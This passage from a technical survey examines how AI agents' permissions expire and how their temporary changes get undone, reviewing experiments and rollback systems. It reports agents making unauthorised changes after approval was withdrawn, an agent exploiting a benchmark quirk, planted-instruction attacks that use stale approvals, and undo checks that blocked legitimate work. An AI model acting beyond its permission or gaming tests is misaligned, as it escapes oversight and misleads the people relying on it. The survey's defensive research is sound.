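Goose reached 100% after one task, because one approval to use the shell covers every later shell command. In Gemini CLI, a user who approves `chmod 644 note.txt`, which sets the permissions of one file, also approves later `chmod` commands on other files. Codex stores narrower rules but applies them in every project, and it doesn't record the project, the task or the reason for the approval.

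Zhang and colleagues then tested whether old approvals help an attacker. They used 508 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in material the agent reads. They ran each of six models on these cases with no earlier approvals, then again with approvals from up to 64 harmless tasks, stored by tool name as in Goose. No attack succeeded without earlier approvals. After 64 tasks, the success rate was 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 27.9% for GPT-4.1 and zero for Claude Sonnet 5, which almost never attempted the harmful action.

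The approval check stopped intervening, and the share of attempted harmful actions that ran without an approval prompt rose from zero to at least 98%. The models did not become more willing to follow the planted instructions.

The experiment probably overstates how much difference stored approvals make in practice, because it treats every prompt as a refusal. Anthropic found that users approve most such prompts, so some of these attacks would have succeeded even with a prompt.

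For GPT-4.1, narrower approvals cut the success rate from 27.9% to 8.8% when they covered only a related group of targets, such as email addresses at one company, and to 2.9% when they covered only the exact target. The rate fell to zero when approvals ended with the task. That result follows from the design, since the harmful action was never part of the current task, but it supports the case for ending approvals this way. The drawback is that the user has to approve the same harmless action again in the next task.

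Even a command that exactly matches an earlier approval can do something different if something it depends on has changed. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 55 cases on the real Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose programs. Stored approvals raised the attackers' success rate by 24.9 percentage points on average, with Codex affected least. PORTICO would have withdrawn such a permission when its subtask ended. But its handles don't record a file's contents when permission is granted, so it could have the same weakness while the permission is active.

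### Telling the agent that its permission has ended

An agent might stop by itself if it knew its permission was gone. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested this by withdrawing an approval, or changing a fact the approval depended on, partway through an agent's task. The prompt said that the agent could make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Each model had 36 runs of each kind, though Claude Fable 5's provider refused some of them.

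| Model | Unauthorised changes with no notice | With a notice | With a tool for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

The agents nearly always respected a withdrawal when told about it, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly checked for withdrawals itself. Two weaker models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 4 31B, made fewer unauthorised changes when notified, but still made 15 and 10 respectively.

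Notifying the agent that its permission has ended is easy and worthwhile, but the notice can arrive after the agent has already issued the command. The service that carries out the change therefore has to check that the approval is still valid when it makes the change. Success scores won't reveal changes made after permission ends. In three customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, the official scoring program gave full credit to such changes because it checked only the final database.

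### ResidualAuth and permissions that depend on other permissions

Withdrawing one permission can end others. Suppose a company authorises a manager's agent to export data, and that agent passes the right to a second agent. If the manager leaves and the company revokes the first agent's right, the second agent should lose its right too. But if the company had also authorised the second agent directly, the second agent should keep its right. A list of who can export data before the manager leaves would be the same in both cases.

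Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, study what a system must remember to tell such cases apart. Take a company and *N* agents in a chain, where each passes a right to the next. Everyone in the chain has the right. Any agent may also have received it directly from somebody further up, and there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible shortcuts of this kind. None of them changes who has the right now, but each could matter after a revocation. The number of histories that look identical today and may need different decisions later is therefore at least

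2^(*N*(*N* − 1)/2)

That number is 8 for three agents and about 35 trillion for ten. Recording which shortcuts exist takes only 45 bits for ten agents, so storage isn't the obstacle. The problem is that a list of current permissions leaves out facts the system needs to keep.

Choi and colleagues turned this into a test for language models. Each question paired two histories that had the same current permissions and the same revocation but opposite correct answers, and a model had to get both right to solve the pair. Four open-weight models solved between 0 and 2 of 16 pairs when given only short extracts from the histories. When a trusted system also supplied the correct decision, they solved 15 or 16.

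GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs when given the full history and none when given only the extracts. The two extracts in each pair were identical, so no model could have solved the pairs from the extracts. The result shows how much information a summary can lose, but it is little evidence of how well the model reasons.

In another test, two models kept their own notes as events arrived, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Using these notes, Qwen3.6 solved 57 of 96 pairs and Gemma 4 solved 61. With an exact record of the grants, which always fitted within the same limit, they solved 94 and 88. The models had room for the necessary facts but failed to keep them, which is a reason to store permissions outside the agent's context.

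Choi and colleagues also compared a check that only advises with one that can block an action. In 128 runs of each kind, Qwen3.6 attempted eight unauthorised actions. All eight took effect with the advisory check, and none did with the blocking check. The model judged permissions no better when the check could block its actions.

The same separation helps after a crash. A saved copy of an agent may include permissions that somebody has since revoked, and restoring the copy could bring them back. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which later revocations override the saved copy.

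## Recording changes and undoing only the temporary ones

Withdrawing a permission doesn't turn off debug mode or close the port, so something still has to reverse those changes. Several tools can reverse an agent's changes, but most act when a task fails, and they return everything to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the system's earlier state. Leftover changes are harder to handle because they usually follow a successful task. Returning the web service to its starting state would turn off debug mode and close the port, but it would also bring back the wrong column name in the query.

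### STRATUS and its undo agent

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of four agents that detect, diagnose and repair faults in a cloud service without human help, and undo a repair if it makes things worse. The system runs on Kubernetes, which keeps a written description of every part of a service, so a program can save a description and reapply it later.

Whether a repair stays depends on a severity score:

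*μ* = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*

Here *A* is the number of active alerts, *V* the number of broken service guarantees and *L* the number of unhealthy machines. The weights set how much each one matters. A repair attempt goes as follows:

1. The repair agent records the current state.
2. It runs up to 20 commands. STRATUS puts each change on a stack, together with the earlier state of the object that changed.
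3. STRATUS measures the severity again. If it is no higher than before, the changes stay.
4. If the severity has risen or the service has crashed, the undo agent goes through the stack from the latest change to the earliest and restores each object.

STRATUS blocks commands that it can't reverse, or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

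With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems when it undid each failed attempt before trying again. It solved three when it retried without undoing the last attempt, and two when it had a single attempt. On another benchmark it solved nine of 18 problems, but in eight of those it took advantage of a quirk of the test, because the injected faults disappeared when it restarted the failing parts.

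The severity score doesn't detect leftover changes, though. Suppose all three weights are 1, and the broken orders page has set off two alerts and broken one service guarantee, for a severity of 3. One batch of commands turns on debug mode, opens the port, grants the administrator role and corrects the query. The page works again, the severity falls to 0, and all four changes stay. If the correction had been wrong and had set off another alert, the undo agent would have reversed all four, so no temporary changes would have remained.

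Chen and colleagues are exploring a version in which a language model can choose to undo only some of the actions on the stack. That would be closer to what clean-up requires, but something would still have to start the undo after a task succeeds.

### Statepoints in Planarian

Kubernetes descriptions don't cover a file that the agent edited on its own machine or a row that it changed in a remote database. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers both with a "statepoint", which contains a copy of the files and running processes in the agent's sandbox and a marker showing how far the agent had got in its sequence of calls to outside services.

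An outside service usually won't let an agent copy its whole state. Planarian therefore passes the agent's requests through a proxy, a program in between, which saves what it needs to reverse each one. The prototype does this for databases. When the agent sends a command that changes rows, the proxy runs three steps as a single unit:

1. It saves the rows as they are.
2. It runs the agent's command.
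3. It records which rows the command affected.

Planarian undoes the agent's requests from last to first, restoring old values and deleting any rows the agent added. It then restores the sandbox. The proxy rejects any request it cannot reverse.

The agent, the program that runs it or the user can ask Planarian for a rollback at any time, not only after a failure. But a rollback always restores a whole statepoint. If the agent took the statepoint before turning on debug mode, going back to it would also undo the corrected query.

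The agent could avoid this problem by changing the order of its work. It could take a statepoint, turn on debug mode, find the wrong column name, roll back, and only then correct the query. The rollback would turn debug mode off but wouldn't erase the agent's context, so the agent would still have the diagnosis. This would work for any change the agent needs only while investigating. It wouldn't work for the administrator role, which the repair script needs to make a lasting change. The prototype also couldn't handle the port, since its proxy covers only databases.

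Saving statepoints with Planarian added only 1% to 3% to the running time in tests on system administration, software configuration and database tasks. Making full copies added 20% to the system administration tasks and 59% to the configuration tasks. Guo and colleagues also report that an agent playing a Mario game scored 15 times as much when it could return to earlier statepoints. Returning to them explains only part of that gain, because taking statepoints without ever using them also raised the score, perhaps by changing the game's timing.

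### YoloFS and changes hidden inside scripts

STRATUS and Planarian's proxy both rely on the commands and requests the agent issues. But a command may do much more than its name suggests. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that bundling many steps into one programmatic action makes them easier to log but often harder to roll back safely.

YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built after their survey of accidents, records changes at the level of files instead. If the agent's build command calls a script that deletes a folder, YoloFS records the deletion, whichever program carried it out.

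YoloFS puts all of the agent's changes in a separate staging area, and the real files stay as they were until the user commits the changes. Meanwhile, the agent sees the files as if its changes had taken effect. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every operation, and the agent can return to any snapshot. Returning doesn't erase later changes, so the agent can go forward again if the return was a mistake, and the user can still inspect the abandoned work.

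Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, one "formatter" deleted the documentation. After each command, YoloFS showed the agent a list of the files that had changed. The prompt contained no instruction to look for damage.

| Outcome | Claude Code alone | Claude Code with YoloFS |
|---|---|---|
| Damage went through | 10 | 0 |
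| Agent asked the user first | 1 | 0 |
| Agent noticed the damage and reversed it | 0 | 8 |
| Agent accepted the damage, but it was still staged | 0 | 3 |

The three tasks in the last row matter most for leftover changes. In one, a setup script replaced two configuration files with production defaults, and the agent judged the new contents "safe and expected for a dependency installation". In another, a repair program reset two configuration files, and the agent assumed this was part of the repair. In the third, a deployment script deleted the source folder. The agent had an accurate list of changes each time but still drew the wrong conclusion.

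YoloFS covers only files, so it would miss the firewall rule and the role. Staging also complicates debug mode, because a web service running outside YoloFS reads the real files and wouldn't see `DEBUG=true` until the user committed the change. To get the error trace, the agent would have to run a copy of the service inside YoloFS, which would be safer anyway.

The commit and discard commands act on all staged changes together. But the list of changes shows each file separately, so an agent could delete the `DEBUG=true` line itself and leave the corrected query for the user to commit.

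### Sagas and Robust Agent Compensation

A program can't undo some actions by copying back an earlier state. An airline won't restore its database to the moment before a customer booked a seat, but it will let the customer cancel. Cancelling is a compensating action, one that counteracts an earlier action without restoring everything as it was. The customer may have to pay a fee, and the airline keeps a record of the booking.

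Garcia-Molina and Salem built a method on this idea in 1987. A saga is a long job divided into smaller steps, each with its own compensating action. If a travel agent books a flight and then a hotel but can't get a car, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. Because the job is divided, the airline doesn't have to keep its records locked while the agent looks for a car.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, apply sagas to language-model agents. Their program intercepts every tool call and writes it to a permanent log. When a call fails, the program does the following:

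1. It tries the call again if the fault looks temporary.
2. If that fails, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the same job.
3. If that fails too, it compensates for every earlier action, starting with the latest.

To undo an action, the program needs to match each tool with another that reverses it, such as `book_flight` with `cancel_flight`. A developer can supply the pairs in the agent's settings or in each tool's description. Otherwise, a language model guesses them. The program also has to find the right inputs for the reversing tool, such as the reference number the airline returned with the booking.

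In a simulated customer service benchmark, an agent with RAC succeeded in 97% of airline tasks and 99% of telecom tasks, compared with 82% and 45% for the same agent without it. A task counts as a success if the agent completes it or declines without leaving side effects. Perera and colleagues also wrote a harder task in which the agent must book flights for three people and the third booking always fails. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent with RAC correctly cancelled the first two bookings in two of three runs, while the agent without it did so in none. With GPT-5.4, neither agent succeeded in any of three runs, so RAC doesn't make recovery reliable.

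RAC wouldn't remove any leftover changes from the web service, because it compensates only after an error that it can't work around. A compensating action for a temporary change also has to run after a success. Programming languages have a feature for this, often called `finally`, which marks code that runs whether or not the preceding code worked.

RAC also treats a tool as harmless if it can't find another tool that reverses the first one's effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because many tools, such as one that prints a message, have nothing to reverse. But agents often change settings through a general tool for running shell commands, which has no matching tool to reverse it, so RAC could easily treat a command that sets `DEBUG=true` as having no side effects.

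Leaving all recovery to a language model can be worse. Perera and colleagues tested SagaLLM, an earlier framework in which the model plans the whole job and its compensations. When they removed its limits on a scheduling task with a permanent fault, SagaLLM replanned the job ten times and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. They had to repair SagaLLM's code to run it, so the original might have done better.

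### Undoing one change and keeping the rest

*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a command line that accepts ordinary language, comes closer to selective clean-up. Each command changes the real files immediately, and the system keeps the old version of every file the command changes. A user can then undo one command while keeping later ones, or restore only some of the files it changed. Because the changes are made to the real files, other programs can read them immediately, which would solve the problem of debug mode in YoloFS.

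| System | What it covers | What starts an undo | Can it undo part of a run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | Kubernetes objects | Higher severity, or a crash | No, it reverses the whole attempt |
| Planarian | Sandbox files and processes, and database changes | A request from the agent, its program or the user | Only everything after a chosen statepoint |
| YoloFS | Files | A request from the agent or user | Only everything after a chosen snapshot |
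| RAC | Tool calls with a known compensating action | An error that retries and alternatives can't fix | No |
| NaSh | Files | A request from the user | Yes, by command or by file |

NaSh is only a design, and Gyawali and colleagues report no tests of it. They also describe a problem that any selective undo will have. If one command installs a package and a later command installs another that depends on it, undoing only the first command breaks the second package. Comparing version numbers can show that somebody changed the same file twice, but not this kind of dependency.

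None of these studies measured how many temporary changes remained after a successful task, and none examined agents in everyday use. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey that includes STRATUS, found only one study with evidence from agent applications in production.

### Grading actions by how reversible they are

A program that plans to undo a change should check beforehand that it can. *Can You Undo It?*, whose three conditions for exact restoration the first section described, also sorts actions into five classes:

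| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act freely |
| R1 | Restorable | Copying back a saved earlier state | Act, then tell the user |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
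| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing can undo it | Never act without approval |

The same action can fall into different classes. Editing a private file is R1 if a program has saved the old version, but it returns to its usual, stricter class if the save fails. Any action that sends information to an outsider is R4, even if the agent can delete the message afterwards.

In the web-service example, turning on debug mode is R1 only if the old settings file is safe and no visitor sees a debug page. The scheme classifies changes to access and credentials as R3, so granting the administrator role is R3 even though one command would reverse it. This precaution is sensible because somebody may use the access before the agent withdraws it.

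The paper applies the classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that agents can connect to. It rates 333 of them R0. Of the 203 that change something, it rates 115 irreversible and only 31 restorable. These ratings are rough. When one author reviewed a sample with help from an AI, the new ratings matched the old ones for 75 of 148 tools, and most of the others were stricter. The reviewer kept the R1 rating for only one of the 31 restorable tools. People who use the scheme will have to agree on details such as whether an automatic notification counts as telling an outsider.

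The paper also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where a program using the classes would have stopped to ask for approval. The program would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 runs where an attacker had succeeded and that action was identifiable. A simpler rule, which asked before every action that changed something, would have stopped it in 18. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the two methods would have asked almost equally often, 1,904 times against 1,895. But the whole advantage came from treating web pages that the agent visits as a way for data to leak out, so these results are little evidence about undoing changes.

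*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having a program work out the undo steps before the agent acts. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. A step that restores the old state exactly scores close to 1, one that compensates for the change with some drawback scores less, and an irreversible action scores 0. The plan gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the action if that score is below 0.8.

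The block often got in the way of legitimate work. Across six models and three kinds of customer-service task, it improved results in only eight of 18 combinations. The model that did best without the block did worse with it on all three kinds of task. For clean-up, working out the undo steps in advance is probably more useful than the block, because the program can store them before the agent can lose track of them.

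### When somebody else has made changes too

STRATUS allows only one of its agents to make changes at a time, and Planarian assumes that nobody else is using the same part of an outside service. On a company's server, however, a colleague may well change something while the agent is working.

*Can You Undo It?* includes a test of what happens then. An agent edits a text file, another person edits it afterwards, and a program tries to undo the agent's edit in one of three ways:

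| Later edit by another person | Restore the saved file | Restore only if nobody has changed it | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Works | Works | Works |
| In a different paragraph | Destroys the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Destroys the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

The results were the same for all four versions of the file. The merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current version, so it can separate the agent's edit from the later one. When the two edits overlap, it leaves the decision to a person.

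A similar test with a database shows why checking that the system matches its starting state isn't enough. The agent created a table, another person added a row to it, and the program then deleted the table. The database matched its starting state, but the other person's row was gone.

A safer method worked on single values. The program saved the old value and ran a command that restored it only if the current value was still the one the agent had written. If somebody had changed a different row, the command still restored the agent's row and left the other alone. The changes in these tests came one after another, so the tests don't show what would happen if two people wrote at the same moment.

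### A change-record procedure

The procedure below combines parts of these systems with the lists and inventories that penetration testers use. Nobody appears to have tested it as a whole. It serves a similar purpose to Weld and Etzioni's restore constraint but doesn't need a complete plan in advance.

A supervisor, which is an ordinary program running outside the model, records the agent's changes and undoes the temporary ones. It keeps the record where the agent can't edit it and has its own permission to reverse the agent's changes.

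1. **Record the starting state.** Before the agent begins, the supervisor lists the settings, permissions, firewall rules and running processes that the agent could affect.
2. **Log each change before it happens.** The entry gives the old value, the new value, the purpose and the condition under which the change should end. If there was no old value, the entry says so.
3. **Compare the final state with the starting state.** The supervisor does this when the agent reports that it has finished, and lists every difference, including any that are missing from the log.
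4. **Mark each difference "keep" or "revert".** The requested result stays. Anything that the agent logged as temporary goes. The supervisor leaves a difference unresolved if it can't tell who made it or why.
5. **Undo the temporary changes, latest first.**
6. **Before each undo, check the current value.** If it isn't the value that the agent wrote, somebody else has changed it.
7. **Read the setting back afterwards,** and run the task's tests again once everything is done.
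8. **Pass unresolved items to the owner,** with the entries from the log.

Undoing changes in reverse order reduces the risk that one undo will block another. The agent turned on debug mode before it granted the administrator role, so it can't have needed the role to edit the settings file. The supervisor can therefore withdraw the role first and still turn debug mode off. Undoing the earliest change first is riskier because a later change may depend on it.

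The check in step 6 has three possible results:

| Current value | What has probably happened | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's new value | Nobody has changed it since | Writes the old value back |
| The old value | Somebody has already restored it | Nothing |
| Any other value | Somebody has changed it since | Leaves it and tells the owner |

The supervisor should check and write the setting in a single operation where the system allows it. Otherwise a colleague could change it between the check and the write.

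### The procedure on the web service

Suppose the agent repairs the orders page as before, but this time leaves the port open as well. The log contains four entries:

| | What changed | Old value | New value | Purpose | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debug setting | No such line | `DEBUG=true` | See the full error | The agent finds the bug |
| 2 | Database firewall group | No such rule | Allow any address | Inspect the database | The inspection is over |
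| 3 | Service account's role | Ordinary | Administrator | Run the repair script | The script finishes |
| 4 | Orders query | Old column name | New column name | Requested by the user | Never |

While the agent works, a colleague adds a rule to the same firewall group so that a reporting server can reach the database. When the agent finishes, the supervisor finds five differences from the starting state. Four match the log, and the fifth is the colleague's rule.

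The supervisor keeps the query and starts by restoring the service account's ordinary role, because the account is still an administrator. The supervisor then reads the account's permissions to confirm the change.

Restoring a saved copy of the whole firewall group would delete the colleague's rule and cut off the reporting server. If the log recorded the group as one value, that value would no longer match what the agent left, so the supervisor would not change it and the port would stay open to the internet until the owner replied. The log therefore has to record each rule separately. The supervisor can then delete the agent's rule, leave the colleague's in place, and try to connect from outside to confirm that the connection fails.

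Finally, it deletes the `DEBUG=true` line and restarts the service. The supervisor should then cause a harmless error and check that the page no longer prints the details, because a running service may go on using the old setting even when the file is correct.

It then runs the orders tests again. If they fail, the page may need one of the changes the supervisor just reversed, most likely the role. The supervisor can restore the role and ask the owner to decide. If they pass, only the colleague's rule is unresolved, and the owner gets a short message saying that somebody added it during the repair.

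If the colleague had instead edited the agent's rule, for example by narrowing it from any address to the office network, the current value would match neither the old value nor the agent's, so the supervisor would leave it alone and report it. The check wouldn't detect a colleague who had started using the open port without editing anything, but recent connections to the database might reveal this.

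### Changes missing from the log

The agent's log entry for the repair script records only that it ran. If the script also created a temporary database account, that change isn't logged. The comparison in step 3 will find the account only if the supervisor included database accounts in its list of the starting state. A file system like YoloFS would catch any file the script changed, but many systems keep accounts and permissions somewhere else.

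Even when the comparison finds the account, the supervisor has to work out who created it, because the script's account and the colleague's firewall rule both appear as differences with no entry in the log. Cloud providers and databases can usually record which user made each change, so the agent should work under an identity that nobody else uses. In this example, the repair script runs under the same service account as the web service, which would make its changes harder to trace.

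### Effects that have already spread

The supervisor can't take back anything that leaked while the port was open or debug mode was on. It can only compensate, for instance by replacing any password that a debug page might have revealed.

The log is also worth keeping after clean-up because it shows when each change began and ended. If the port was open from 14:05 to 14:40, the owner has to check only 35 minutes of connections.

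### Crashes before the last step

An agent that crashes can't clean up its changes. In one case from the survey by Zhong and colleagues, an agent deleted many files and then crashed, which also destroyed the checkpoints the user needed to restore them. Keeping the record of changes and the undo mechanism outside the agent's program avoids this.

A crash may interrupt a change. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for agent systems, marks every action in its log as incomplete or complete. If the supervisor does the same, it can find the incomplete entries after a crash and check the setting each one refers to. For example, if the entry for the firewall rule is incomplete, the supervisor checks whether the rule exists. If it does, the agent opened the port before the crash, and the supervisor deletes the rule. If it doesn't, there is nothing to undo.

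This works only if the supervisor writes each entry before the change takes place. If it wrote the entry afterwards, a crash in between would leave a port open with no entry in the log.

The supervisor can also crash. Because it checks the current value before each undo, it can safely restart the clean-up from the beginning and skip whatever it has already restored. The most dangerous changes should also have an expiry time, in case the supervisor never restarts.

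### Wrong decisions about what to keep

The hardest step to automate is deciding which changes to keep. A comparison can show that a configuration file changed, but not whether the user wanted the change. The agent in the YoloFS tests got this wrong three times.

Having the agent state the purpose of each change before making it should help, because at that point it is easier to tell a repair from a diagnostic step. An agent that turns on debug mode "to see the full error" has already explained why the setting can be undone afterward. But the model's explanation may be wrong. An agent that grants the administrator role because the service "needs it" will have logged a temporary change as a permanent one.

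Wrongly removing something is also easier to notice than wrongly keeping it. If the supervisor removes something the page needs, the tests will probably fail within minutes, whereas keeping an unnecessary role won't make anything fail. This is another reason to revert settings and permissions when in doubt, although the supervisor should still keep files it is unsure about unless it has saved copies.
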